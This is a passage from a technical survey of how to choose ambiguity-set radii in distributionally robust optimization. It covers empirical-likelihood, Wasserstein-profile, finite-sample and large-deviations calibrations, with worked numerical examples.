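Lam's test fixed the order at 30 units in advance. A decision-maker who picks the order from the data also faces the optimizer's curse. Suppose the firm with ten identical suppliers computes an upper bound for each one, 1.645 standard errors above its average, so that each bound is valid 95 per cent of the time. The firm then picks the supplier with the lowest bound. Because the suppliers are identical, that bound is valid only if all ten are. If the records are independent, the probability of this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To restore 95 per cent validity, the firm has to raise the margin from 6.6 to 10.3 cost units.

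A ball that contains P avoids this problem because its bounds are valid for all ten suppliers at once. The problem can arise when an analyst builds a separate set for each decision. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) points out that each set can have the promised coverage on its own while the set for the chosen decision lacks it, because the choice depends on the sample used to build the sets.

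Lam enlarges the ball until the bounds hold for all decisions simultaneously. Let G(x) be the standardized error of the sample average for decision x. In large samples, G(x) is approximately normal for each x, and the correlation between G(x) and G(x′) equals the correlation between the two decisions' losses. The squares G(x)² over all decisions form a chi-square process. Lam replaces 3.84 with q, the level that the highest of these squares exceeds with probability β. The analyst can estimate the correlations from the sample, so finding q does not require knowing P.

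The size of q depends on how differently the decisions respond to sampling error. If all the losses rise and fall together, q is still 3.84. For ten decisions with independent errors it is 7.84. When the decision is a single number that varies continuously, Lam finds q by solving

P(χ²₁ ≥ q) + (S/π)·e^(−q/2) = β,

where χ²₁ is a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom and S measures how much the standardized loss changes over the range of decisions. Take an investor who can split money in any proportion between two uncorrelated assets with equal variance. As the split changes, the standardized loss traces a quarter of a circle of radius 1, so S = π/2. The equation then gives q ≈ 5.54 at β = 0.05, which raises the relative-entropy radius for 100 observations from 0.019 to 0.028. The relative increase is smaller at higher confidence levels. At β = 0.001 the investor needs 13.1 instead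 of 10.8.

In a second experiment, Lam checked 20 order quantities at once, with k = 5 possible values and 30 observations. The bounds held for all 20 orders in 98.8 per cent of samples with k − 1 degrees of freedom, 85.9 per cent with one degree of freedom and 94.6 per cent with q. With only five possible values, a radius chosen for coverage is therefore only slightly too large for bounding all the orders at once. For continuous demand and upper bounds only, the bounds held in 83.9 per cent of samples with one degree of freedom and 20 observations, and in 89.5 per cent with 80 observations. With q, they held in 93.6 to 96.5 per cent at all the sample sizes tested.

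These results require the central limit theorem to hold for all decisions together, which rules out very flexible families of losses. It is enough that a small change in the decision changes the loss by at most a proportional amount, where the factor of proportionality may depend on ξ but must have a finite second moment.

### Optimal values and one-sided bounds

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, show that one degree of freedom can be enough even when the decision depends on the data. They bound J*, the lowest true expected loss that any decision achieves. Their upper limit is the ordinary certificate, and their lower limit is the lowest expected loss that any decision achieves under any distribution in the ball. If only one decision attains J*, the probability that J* lies between these limits tends to 95 per cent.

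This is because the robust decision approaches the best one as data accumulate, and nearby decisions have almost the same sampling error, so in the limit only one expected loss has to be bounded. By the same argument, the chosen decision's true expected loss exceeds J* by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/√N, so the certificate is reliable for that decision too.

If several decisions tie for the best, the certificate has to be high enough at all of them. For ten identical suppliers, Duchi and colleagues' formula again gives a reliability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, and more deliveries do not improve it. If one supplier is slightly cheaper, reliability reaches 95 per cent only once there is enough data to distinguish that supplier from the rest. Duchi and colleagues call the condition that the best decision be unique stringent, and say that finding a method that adapts to the number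 of optimal decisions without being too cautious is an open problem.

The results apply to every divergence whose φ is three times differentiable near 1, and the data can be continuous. The radius is φ''(1)·q/(2N), with q = 3.84 for a two-sided interval. For the chi-square divergence, this is 3.84/N. The worst case is m + √(q·v/N) for all these divergences, up to an error smaller than 1/√N.

With a two-sided 95 per cent interval, the true value lies above the interval 2.5 per cent of the time and below it 2.5 per cent of the time. A certificate fails only if the true value lies above it, so for 95 per cent reliability Duchi and colleagues use the 90 per cent quantile of chi-square with one degree of freedom, which is 2.71, or 1.645². The following figures are for relative entropy with N = 100.

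| What the bound must hold for, at 95 per cent | q | Radius | Margin in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All k = 10 probabilities | 16.92 | 0.085 | 4.11 |
| Every split between two uncorrelated assets, two-sided | 5.54 | 0.028 | 2.35 |
| One expected loss, two-sided | 3.84 | 0.019 | 1.96 |
| One expected loss, one-sided | 2.71 | 0.0135 | 1.645 |

All but the first of these radii rest on large-sample theory for the expected loss, which may need a very large sample to be accurate. Duchi and colleagues ran 1,250 simulations for each of several problems, using the chi-square divergence and the two-sided radius. The third problem in the table below minimizes an average of the worst losses when the probability of a value beyond t falls only like 1/t³. Each entry is the percentage of samples in which the interval contained J*.

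| Observations | Portfolio of 20 assets | Newsvendor with 20 products | Average of the worst losses, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.2 | 30.1 | 29.0 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 77.7 | 46.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.3 | 92.8 | 53.1 |
| 10,000 | 96.4 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| 100,000 | not run | not run | 94.2 |

According to the paper, the shortfall in the third problem occurs because the robust estimate is still optimistic, which makes the certificate too low. With 20 observations, an ordinary normal interval around the sample-average optimum contained J* more often in all five problems tested.

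### The smallest Wasserstein ball that makes the best decision plausible

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, apply a similar idea to Wasserstein balls. They require the ball to contain at least one of the many distributions that have the same optimal decision as P, but not necessarily P itself.

For any decision x, let the profile function R(x) be the distance from the empirical distribution to the nearest distribution under which x is optimal. The radius is set so that, with probability 1 − β, R(x*) is no larger than the radius, where x* is the truly optimal decision. When this holds, x* is optimal under some distribution in the ball. *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation* (2019) uses the set of decisions with R(x) no larger than the radius as a confidence region for x*. Blanchet,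 Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, describe calculating R(x) as projecting the sample onto the distributions that make x optimal.

Estimating a mean under squared loss is the simplest case. The loss is (ξ − x)², and x is optimal under a distribution exactly when x is its mean. Making the true mean μ optimal therefore requires moving the sample mean from m to μ. Adding μ − m to every observation does this at a type-2 distance of |m − μ|. No transport plan gives a smaller distance, because the root mean square of the moves is at least the absolute value of their average. The 95 per cent quantile of this distance is about 1.96σ/√N, so with σ = 20 and N = 100 the radius is 3.92. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy state the radius as a squared distance, which would be 15.4.

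In higher dimensions, the profile radius is much smaller than the radius needed for coverage. For example, suppose there are five independent demands, each uniform between 0 and 1, with 1,000 observations and distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate. The profile radius for estimating all five means is about 0.023, compared with 0.56 from the general coverage bound. By the volume argument, a ball with a radius below 0.105 never contains P in this case, so the ball with the profile radius has zero coverage.

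The same reasoning applies to other smooth problems. If no constraint binds, the average gradient of the loss is zero at an optimal decision. Under the empirical distribution, the average gradient at x* differs from zero by order 1/√N. The opponent only has to move the data far enough to cancel this error, so the radius also falls like 1/√N when the dimension is fixed. Unlike empirical likelihood, the method usually requires the analyst to estimate some features of P, such as σ in the example above.

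The most detailed result concerns the square-root Lasso, where the radius of a type-2 ball equals the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the errors are normal and that the analyst has scaled each of the d inputs so that its squares average 1. Blanchet and colleagues then give the radius

ε = (π/(π − 2)) · z/√N,

where z is the 1 − β/(2d) quantile of the standard normal distribution. With 700 observations, 300 inputs and β = 0.05, the radius is 0.39. Doubling the number of inputs raises it only to 0.41, since z grows roughly like √(log d). The noise level does not appear in the formula. Statisticians had already derived penalties of the same order by other means, which the authors count in favour of the approach.

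They tested the method on simulated data with 300 or 600 inputs, only three of which affected the outcome, and between 350 and 10,000 observations. The certificate was above 100, the lowest possible mean squared error, in 96.3 to 97.7 per cent of runs. This is a weaker test than reliability, which compares the certificate with the fitted model's own mean squared error on new data. That error is higher than the lowest possible, and averaged 122.6 with 300 inputs and 350 observations.

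A profile radius is designed to make x* plausible, and sometimes it does so without making the certificate reliable. Consider a newsvendor who buys at 1 and sells at 5, with demand uniform between 0 and 100. The best order is 80, because it is optimal to meet all demand 80 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100, the share of demands below 80 is typically wrong by about four percentage points. An opponent can correct this error by moving the observations closest to 80 a short distance across it, so the 95 per cent profile radius in a type-1 ball is only about 0.3. The loss has a steepness of 5, so the penalty is about 1.5, while the standard error of the average loss is about 13. The certificate would be high enough only slightly more than half the time. Blanchet and colleagues' limit theorem does not cover this problem, because it assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with the data.

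### The case for full coverage

The guarantees for the smaller balls rely on information about the loss. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* distinguishes coverage that serves any task from a guarantee for the certificate of one task, and describes the standard Wasserstein radius as "universal and safe" but "not necessarily tight". Universal coverage has three advantages that can justify the larger ball.

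The guarantee can hold at the actual sample size. The calibrations based on empirical likelihood and the profile function are mostly justified only as N grows, although finite-sample bounds with the same 1/√N rate exist for some families of losses. If a flood wall fails on 1 per cent of days, 37 per cent of 100-day samples contain no failure. Every reweighting of such a sample gives failure zero probability, so a ball on the observed points has a reliability of at most 63 per cent, whatever its radius. For a likelihood set that allows for the unseen failure, Agrawal's finite-sample bound gives a radius of 0.057, and the certified upper bound on the probability of failure after 100 days without one is about 5.6 per cent.

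Coverage also protects every loss at once. Lam acknowledges that a ball calibrated by empirical likelihood depends on the loss, whereas a confidence region for P does not. The difference between the two radii narrows as the number of losses to be protected grows. Bounding every weighted sum of d quantities requires d degrees of freedom if none is redundant, by Owen's theorem for several averages, which Duchi and colleagues extend to other divergences. For five demands, q is 11.07. When the uncertain quantity has k possible values, any loss is a weighted sum of k indicators, each showing whether one value occurred. Only k − 1 of them are free, so the theorem gives the same radius as coverage. A firm that wants a guarantee for every possible loss therefore needs a radius at least as large as Ben-Tal and colleagues' in the large-sample limit.

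Finally, if the ball contains the true distribution, the guarantee holds even for losses chosen after seeing the data. A forecaster with 1,000 distinct records of weather and demand can find a function that reproduces every recorded demand exactly. Its loss is zero at every observation, so the certificate from any ball of reweighted data is also zero, however badly the function predicts new demands. Lam's conditions exclude such a flexible family of forecasts. The small Wasserstein ball for the five means has a similar weakness. If the loss is the distance to the nearest observation, the certificate is at most 0.023, although the true expected loss is at least 0.105.

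## Can a finite-sample guarantee avoid the dependence on dimension?

The radii from empirical likelihood and the profile function rest mostly on large-sample theory. The radius chosen to guarantee coverage is valid at every N, but it shrinks only like N^(−1/d). Several papers have since proved guarantees that hold at a given N with a radius of order 1/√N, by restricting the losses or making assumptions about P. The exponent then usually no longer depends on the dimension of the data, but the guarantee depends on the variety of available decisions.

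### Losses that depend on one combination of the data

A portfolio's loss depends on the returns ξ of d assets only through one number, the weighted sum x · ξ. Linear regression and linear classification have the same structure. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that this structure reduces the robust problem to one dimension. As Q ranges over a ball of radius ε around the sample, the distribution of x · ξ ranges over exactly the one-dimensional ball of radius ε‖x‖_* around the observed values of x · ξ.

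Moving ξ by some distance changes x · ξ by at most ‖x‖_* times that distance, so every distribution in the large ball projects into the small one. Conversely, x · ξ changes at this full rate when ξ moves in a certain direction. The opponent can therefore produce any change in x · ξ by moving ξ the shortest possible distance, provided that ξ can take any value in the robust problem.

The certificate is therefore valid whenever the one-dimensional ball contains the true distribution of x · ξ. For example, if the loss depends only on the average of five demands between 0 and 1, and distance is the largest change in any coordinate, then ‖x‖_* is 1. With 1,000 observations and β = 0.05, a type-1 radius of 0.055 is enough for the guarantee, whereas ensuring that the ball contains P requires 0.56. If the demands are independent and uniform, no ball with a radius below 0.105 contains P, so the guarantee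 holds even though the ball of radius 0.055 never contains P. The guarantee also holds for every function of the average demand, including discontinuous ones.

If the loss depends on k combinations of the data, the same projection leaves a k-dimensional ball, and the radius falls like N^(−1/k) when k is at least 3. For example, if the loss depends on three of nine demands, the radius for 1,000 observations is 0.41 instead of 0.88.

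All these radii assume that the decision-maker fixed the combination before seeing the data. Wu and colleagues insert the optimal x into their bound for a fixed x, which is invalid because the optimal x depends on the sample. They also prove a bound that holds for all decisions at once, which avoids this problem. They place a grid over the decisions so that every decision lies within 1/N of a grid point, and divide the failure probability among the grid points. The logarithm of the number of grid points grows like d ln N, so the radius is of order √(d ln N/N). The certificate also needs a term of order 1/N to cover decisions between grid points.

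For bounded data, a different argument covers all weighted sums without an extra term. In one dimension, the type-1 distance is the area between two cumulative distribution functions, so on a range of length 1 it is at most the largest gap between them. Each gap is the difference between the true probability of a half-space (the set of all ξ with x · ξ ≤ c) and the share of the sample in it. Half-spaces can divide 1,000 points in five dimensions in at most K = 16.5 trillion ways, far fewer than the 2^1,000 possible subsets. The largest gap over all half-spaces is therefore at most √(2 ln K/N) ≈ 0.247 on average, and McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.039 for a 95 per cent guarantee.

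| Five demands, β = 0.05 | Radius, N = 1,000 | Radius, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One weighted average, fixed in advance | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Every weighted average at once | 0.285 | 0.037 |
| Every loss, through coverage | 0.564 | 0.213 |
| Lower limit for any ball that contains a uniform P | 0.105 | 0.042 |

With 100,000 observations, a ball of radius 0.037 cannot contain P if P is uniform, but its certificates for all weighted averages hold simultaneously with probability at least 95 per cent. With 1,000 observations, choosing the weights from the data instead of fixing them in advance makes the required radius about five times as large.

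Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani had already proved a 1/√N rate for linear models with type-1 balls and convex Lipschitz losses in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2019). The projection argument also covers criteria that are not expected losses, such as the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. Both papers assume decisions are bounded and stay away from zero. Wu and colleagues need the second condition because the radius of the projected ball, ε‖x‖_*, shrinks with x, while their bound on the sampling error does not.

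### Bounding the error in the loss instead of the distribution

Many losses depend on the data in more complicated ways. For these, *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) bounds how far the sample average of each loss can fall below its true expectation, rather than how far the sample is from P. It then shows that the robust penalty offsets this shortfall.

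Gao assumes that for some constant τ, every distribution Q satisfies

W(Q, P)² ≤ τ · D(Q‖P),

where D is relative entropy. A distribution that is hard to tell apart from P must then also be close to it in Wasserstein distance. For type 1, such a τ exists exactly when the average of exp(a‖ξ‖²) is finite for some a > 0. If no two values of ξ are more than Δ apart, τ = Δ²/2 works, by Pinsker's inequality. Type 2 requires more of P, but the normal distribution still qualifies.

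For one fixed loss, let R(ε) be the most that any distribution within distance ε of P can lower the expected loss. Gao proves that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the sample average falls short of the true expected loss by at most R(√(τt/N)). A short proof uses Csiszár's exact formula, the one that Balsubramani applied to coverage:

1. Call a sample misleading if its average falls short by more than R(√(τt/N)), and let ω be the distribution of one observation, given that the sample is misleading.
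2. The expected loss under ω is then also too low by more than this amount, so ω must be farther than √(τt/N) from P.
3. By the assumption on P, D(ω‖P) is greater than t/N.
4. By Csiszár's formula, the probability of a misleading sample is at most e^(−N·D(ω‖P)), which is less than e^(−t).

For a loss with maximum steepness L, R(ε) is at most Lε. If the loss is also convex and ξ can take any value in the robust problem, a type-1 ball adds exactly Lε to the sample average. A radius of √(τt/N) is therefore enough. For the five demands with 1,000 observations, this radius is 0.039. For a smooth loss and a type-2 ball, the root mean square of the gradient replaces L, up to a term of order 1/N. This lowers the penalty for a loss that is steep only where data are rare.

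The bound must also hold for all decisions at once. For ten decisions, dividing the failure probability by ten is enough, which raises t from 3.0 to 5.3 and the radius by a third. For a continuous set of decisions, a grid again gives a radius of order √(d ln N/N), where d is now the dimension of the decision. Gao applies this to a newsvendor who sets the order as a weighted sum of d features, such as prices and weather. The radius then also includes the ratio of two unit costs, those of surplus and shortage, with the larger divided by the smaller. These costs are the slopes of the loss, and because demand can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero, the worst case may reach only the smaller slope.

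Gao's sharper bound uses Rademacher complexity. This measure multiplies the loss on each observation by a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, averages the signed losses for each decision, and takes the expected value of the largest average over all decisions. Because the signs are random, it measures how well the family of losses can fit noise. The local version limits the steepness of the losses to √r and scales down any that are steeper. The limit matters because the certificate adds a penalty proportional to each loss's steepness. If the bound on the sampling error were the same for every loss, the small penalties on flat losses could not cover it.

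Let ψ(r) be an upper bound on the local complexity that grows no faster than √r, and let r* be the value where ψ(r*) = r*. For type-1 balls, Gao sets the radius to

ε = 2√(τt/N) + √(4r* + 2/N).

The true expected loss of every decision is then at most its worst-case loss plus 4r* + 2/N. The failure probability is e^(−t) times a factor that grows like log N.

In linear classification, for example, ξ is the list of inputs multiplied by a label of +1 or −1, and the loss is max(0, 1 − x · ξ). If M is the average squared length of ξ, the local complexity of the scores x · ξ is at most √(rM/N), so r* = M/N. If neither x nor ξ is ever longer than 1, then with the slightly larger constants that Gao gives for losses of this form, the radius at β = 0.05 is 0.35 for 1,000 observations and 0.036 for 100,000. The extra terms are 0.006 and 0.00006, and neither they nor the radii depend on the number of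 inputs.

The radius is independent of dimension only if M stays fixed. If each of d inputs has an average square of 1, then M = d and the radius is of order √(d/N). The constants for Gao's mean–variance portfolio contain the average fourth power of the length of the return vector. For 20 independent standard normal returns, that average is 440, which alone contributes √(440/1,000) ≈ 0.66 to the radius at N = 1,000. This contribution scales as d/√N. For a neural network with one hidden layer, Gao obtains a radius of order √(h/N), where h is the number of hidden units.

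Gao also states the linear result for regression in which the opponent can move the inputs but not the outcomes. In this setting, the result fails at x = 0 because the loss depends only on the outcomes, so the penalty is zero, but the sample average still has an error of order 1/√N. Keeping x away from zero avoids this but requires a larger radius.

### Certificates without an extra term

Gao's certificate is an upper bound only after adding a term of order 1/N. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes this term by working with λ, the multiplier on distance in the dual formula. For a transport budget s, the worst case is the minimum over λ of λs plus an average over the sample. Replacing that average with its expectation under the true distribution P causes an error of order 1/√N. If λ never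 falls below some positive level, the error is at most λα/√N for a constant α, which has the same effect as reducing the budget from s to s − α/√N. The certificate is then at least the worst case over a slightly smaller ball around P. Since that ball contains P, the certificate is at least the true expected loss.

The multiplier λ falls to zero once the radius is large enough for all the mass to move to the worst possible value. Azizian and colleagues call the smallest radius at which this happens for some decision the critical radius. If the loss equals a demand that is uniform between 0 and 1, the critical type-1 radius is 0.5. Beyond the critical radius, the certificate is the worst possible loss, which is valid but uninformative. A useful radius must therefore lie between a multiple of 1/√N and the critical radius.

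Azizian and colleagues use type-2 balls, whose budget is the square of the radius. They show that λ grows like 1/ε as the radius ε shrinks, so a radius of order 1/√N is enough. They assume that the data are bounded, that the losses are twice differentiable, and that the average squared gradient of the loss under P stays above a positive constant for all decisions.

To see why the condition on the gradient matters, suppose that ξ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the loss is 3ξ² − 2ξ³, which rises from 0 to 1 with zero slope at both ends. Moving mass from 0 to z raises its loss by at most 3z² and uses z² of the budget, so a type-2 ball adds at most 3ε² to the sample average. With 10,000 observations and ε = 1/√N = 0.01, the penalty is at most 0.0003 while the standard error is 0.005, so the certificate is too low almost half the time. A reliability of 95 per cent requires a radius of about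 0.054, which is of order N^(−1/4).

The example also contradicts Wu and colleagues, who state the 1/√N rate for balls of every type. They rely on Fournier and Guillin's theorem, which bounds the p-th power of the type-p distance. For type 2 in one dimension, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the distance itself falls like N^(−1/4).

Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, drop the conditions on smoothness and gradients. Their theorem covers almost any continuous cost of moving data and any continuous loss from a family of limited complexity, including neural networks whose activation functions have kinks. The data must still be bounded, and no decision may give the same loss for every value that P can produce. The radius is α/√N, where α includes a complexity measure that grows like the square root of the number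 of parameters. This radius is in units of transport cost, so with squared distance as the cost, it corresponds to a distance of order N^(−1/4). For type-2 balls, their rate is therefore slower than that of Azizian and colleagues, and the example shows that this is unavoidable without a condition on the gradient.

The generality makes the constants very large. For a single loss equal to one demand that is uniform between 0 and 1, Le and Malick's formula gives α ≈ 587 at β = 0.05. The theorem then requires at least about 24 million observations, at which point the radius is 0.12. Gao's bound for one fixed loss gives a radius of 0.039 with 1,000 observations. Le and Malick suggest that using the structure of specific models would improve the constants.

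Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, keep the radius fixed as N grows. They apply their results to adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker alters the inputs of a machine learning model. They compare the robust problem's optimal value around the sample with its optimal value around P. If losses lie between 0 and B, the probability that one exceeds the other by more than a complexity term plus s is at most exp(−2s²N/B²). For B = 1, N = 1,000 and a probability of 5 per cent, s is again 0.039.

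Their results cover transport costs that are zero up to some distance and positive beyond it, so the attacker can move an input freely within that distance. For classification, they also cover sets that combine a divergence with transport, which let the attacker both reweight and move the data. These bounds show that, for a chosen radius, the robust value computed from the sample is close to the true robust value, but they don't show how small the radius can be.

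### Variance bounds and faster rates

Divergence balls have a similar finite-sample theory, with variance in place of steepness. If losses lie between 0 and M, a version of Bernstein's inequality bounds the true expected loss of a fixed decision by

m + √(2vt/N) + 7Mt/(3(N − 1))

with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t), where m and v are the sample mean and variance of the losses. Where the square-root formula for the chi-square ball holds, a radius of r = 2t/N produces the first two terms. The last term has to stay, because reweighting cannot give any probability to a flood that the sample lacks.

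*Variance-Based Regularization with Convex Objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2019) extends this to families of decisions, where t also has to cover the complexity of the family. The robust decision's expected loss exceeds that of any alternative by at most a multiple of √(t · variance/N), where the variance is that of the alternative's loss, plus a term of order t/N. If some decision is nearly optimal and its loss hardly varies, the robust decision is therefore within about t/N of the optimum.

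A rate of 1/N is also possible when the variance is not small, if the true expected loss curves upwards around the best decision x*. Let g be the amount by which the true expected loss of the robust decision x exceeds that of x*. Suppose that g is at least a constant multiple of ‖x − x*‖², and that losses change at most in proportion to the change in the decision. Then the variance of the difference between the two decisions' losses is at most a constant multiple of g. The sampling error in that difference and the difference between the two variance penalties are therefore both of order √(g/N). Since x has a lower certificate than x*, g is also at most of this order. This means g ≤ C√(g/N) for some constant C, which implies g ≤ C²/N.

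For example, when estimating a mean under squared loss with a standard deviation of 20 and 100 observations, the sample mean is typically off by 2, which adds only 4 to the minimum expected loss of 400. The faster rate applies only to the quality of the decision. The certificate must still allow for an error of order 1/√N in the estimate of the expected loss.

### Bounds that depend only on the best decision

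Most of these bounds grow with the variety of decisions. Zeng and Lam avoid this in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) by using coverage, as the Wasserstein coverage radius does. If the set contains P, the robust decision's true expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case expected loss of x* over the set. The robust decision is therefore worse than x* by at most the gap between the worst-case and true expected losses of x*. This bound is not affected by how many other decisions there are or how irregular their losses are.

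For a type-1 Wasserstein ball that contains P, the gap is at most 2ε times the steepness of the loss at x*. But the radius must be large enough for coverage, so the bound again shrinks at the rate N^(−1/d). With Staib and Jegelka's kernel distance, a radius of about 0.11 gives coverage for 1,000 observations in any dimension. If the loss at x* has norm 1, the robust decision's expected loss is within 0.22 of the optimum, however large the family of decisions is. But the norm of a loss with a fixed shape can grow exponentially with d. Le and Malick note that Zeng and Lam's guarantees depend exponentially on the dimension, and that it is unclear whether any dimension-free bound is possible for families without a finite list of parameters. The kernel guarantee is therefore only a partial answer, because it replaces the complexity of the whole family with the smoothness of one unknown loss.

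### Smaller sets that still contain the true distribution

A decision-maker solving many problems with the same data may still want coverage. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shrink the set by assuming that the uncertain quantity consists of independent components. They build a Wasserstein ball for each component's distribution, and their set contains the products of one distribution from each ball. Because the components are independent, the coverage of the whole set is the product of the balls' coverages. The set shrinks at the rate N^(−1/d_max), where d_max ≥ 3 is the dimension of the largest component.

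When five demands are independent, each can have its own one-dimensional ball, with a radius that shrinks at the rate 1/√N. For a joint coverage of 95 per cent, each ball needs a coverage of 99 per cent. With 1,000 observations, this requires a radius of 0.064 per demand, compared with 0.56 for a single ball around the joint sample.

The set is centred on the product of the five empirical distributions, which treats every combination of observed demands as possible. With 1,000 observations of each demand, there are 10¹⁵ combinations. If the loss is a sum of separate functions of each demand, the dual problem splits into five small problems that don't involve the combinations. Chaouach and colleagues also construct a larger, convex set with the same rate, in which one transport plan stays within a separate budget for each component. This set allows a much wider class of losses, but for a general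 loss the dual still averages over all the combinations.

If the components are not independent, more data do not correct the error. Suppose two products always have equal demand, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A warehouse that overflows when both demands are 1 will overflow half the time, but the certificate converges to one quarter as the radii shrink.

Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the range of the data into regions and give the mass that starts in each region its own transport budget. The opponent then cannot use the whole budget in the one region that matters for a decision. This approach does not assume independence.

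Papagoudis and Boskos tested the sets on the location of two fire stations, each serving part of a long, narrow city, with 100 incidents per sample. To compare the sets fairly, they used simulation to give each a coverage of about 70 per cent over a known family of distributions. The ordinary ball needed a radius of 0.319, and the three regions needed budgets of 0.100, 0.195 and 0.109. These budgets add up to 0.404, more than the ball's radius, but the opponent cannot use one region's budget in another. In 100 trials, the local sets gave a lower true expected cost than the ball in 93 per cent of cases for one station and 68 per cent for the other. Papagoudis and Boskos leave a formula for the budgets at a given N to future work, so for now an analyst can calibrate them only by assuming a family of distributions and simulating from it.

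## Which radius is least cautious for a promised failure rate?

The methods described so far start with a kind of ball and then look for a radius that gives a guarantee, whereas Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, start with the guarantee. They consider every continuous rule that turns the empirical distribution into an estimate of a decision's expected loss, whether or not the rule uses an ambiguity set. For every decision and every possible P, the probability that the estimate falls below the true expected loss must decay at least as fast as e^(−rN), where the decision-maker chooses the rate r. Among the rules that satisfy this guarantee, they look for the one with the lowest estimates.

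The sample average does not meet the promised failure rate for any positive r, because for a fixed decision whose loss varies, it underestimates the expected loss about half the time in large samples. The worst possible loss always meets the promised rate, but it ignores the data. Finding the best rule between these extremes requires knowing how fast the probability of a misleading sample falls as the sample size grows.

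### Sanov's theorem

Large deviations theory studies how quickly unusual samples become improbable as N grows. For a quantity with k possible values, the main result is Sanov's theorem. Let E be a set of distributions. Under mild conditions on E and P,

probability that P_N lies in E = e^(−N·I + o(N)),

where I is the smallest value of D(T‖P) over all T in E, and o(N) is a term that becomes negligible compared with N. As in the method of types, the number of possible lists of shares grows only polynomially with N, so the likeliest list in E, the one with the smallest relative entropy, determines the exponent.

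For example, let E be the event that a fair coin lands heads at least 70 per cent of the time. Then I = D(0.7‖0.5) ≈ 0.082. With 100 tosses, the exact probability is about 0.00004, so the exponent per toss is 0.101, and with 1,000 tosses it is 0.085.

### The optimal ball

Van Parys and colleagues prove that the best rule is the worst-case expected loss over all distributions Q with D(P_N‖Q) ≤ r. These distributions form the likelihood set, and its radius r equals the promised rate. No rule that achieves that rate gives a lower estimate for any decision after any sample.

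The direction of the relative entropy matters because the reversed ball cannot allow for values missing from the sample. If the true chance of a wet day is 2 per cent, a record of N days contains no wet day with probability 0.98^N, or about e^(−0.020N), which decays more slowly than the e^(−0.03N) promised when r = 0.03. Liu and colleagues show that the same problem affects every estimate that never exceeds the worst loss in the sample, because a bad outcome can be so rare that the probability of missing it decays more slowly than any promised rate.

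The likelihood set meets the promised failure rate because, by the coverage argument, its estimate can be too low only when D(P_N‖P) > r. By Sanov's theorem, the probability of that event decays exponentially in N at a rate of at least r.

The builder's problem shows why a lower estimate fails. Suppose r = 0.03 and 10 per cent of the recorded days were wet. The likelihood set then allows for a chance of rain of up to 18.9 per cent. Suppose a rival rule allows for only 17 per cent after the same record, and the true chance is 18 per cent. The rival rule is continuous, so it is too low after all records close to this one as well. Since D(0.1‖0.18) ≈ 0.025, the probability of such a record decays only like e^(−0.025N), which is slower than the promised e^(−0.03N). At N = 1,000, the first expression is about 150 times the second, and the ratio keeps growing with N.

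The general proof follows the same steps. Moving the worst distribution in the ball slightly towards the observed shares brings its relative entropy below r, and a small enough move keeps its expected loss above the rival estimate. If the resulting distribution is the true one, the rival rule fails more often than promised.

The probability that the ball misses P also decays at rate r, although Van Parys and colleagues stress that they do not choose the ball as a confidence region for P. Requiring coverage therefore adds no caution when only the exponential rate counts. The factors that separate coverage from weaker guarantees, such as the method of types' (N+1)^k, grow too slowly to affect that rate. For the same reason, requiring the promised rate only for the chosen decision does not allow a lower certificate. Liu and colleagues prove a matching result for ambiguity sets. When k is finite,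 every closed convex set that meets the promised rate for all losses must contain the likelihood set of radius r.

### From a promised rate to a radius

If we ignore polynomial factors, setting e^(−rN) equal to β gives r = ln(1/β)/N. For β = 0.05 and N = 100, this is ln(20)/100 ≈ 0.030. When r is small, the estimate is approximately m + √(2rv), where m and v are the sample mean and variance of the losses. The margin added to m is then √(2 ln 20) ≈ 2.45 standard errors, which is more than the 1.645 needed for one expected loss but less than the 4.11 needed for coverage when k = 10.

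This radius equals the chi-square coverage radius for k = 3, because a chi-square variable with two degrees of freedom exceeds x with probability e^(−x/2). With ten possible values, the ball contains P only about 26 per cent of the time in large samples.

For one fixed decision with a well-behaved loss, the radius is too cautious. At a promised failure rate of 5 per cent, it gives a margin of 2.45 standard errors, which a normal variable exceeds only 0.7 per cent of the time. For a threshold z standard errors above the mean, N times Sanov's rate approaches z²/2, but the true exponent is larger. At z = 1.645, z²/2 is 1.35 and the true exponent is 3.00. Balsubramani's formulas imply that this gap grows only like ln z, so it matters less for very small failure probabilities. At β = 0.000001, the rate gives a margin of 5.26 standard errors, while the normal distribution requires 4.75.

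Rare events require the larger radius, r = 0.030. If a flood wall has not failed in 100 days, the likelihood set with this radius allows for a daily failure probability of up to 1 − e^(−0.030), or about 2.95 per cent. A wall with exactly this failure probability would survive 100 days 5 per cent of the time, so with any smaller radius the bound could be too low more than 5 per cent of the time. The one-sided radius for a single expected loss, 0.0135, gives a bound of only 1.3 per cent. This bound would be too low for a wall that fails on 2 per cent of days, yet such a wall has a 13 per cent chance of surviving 100 days.

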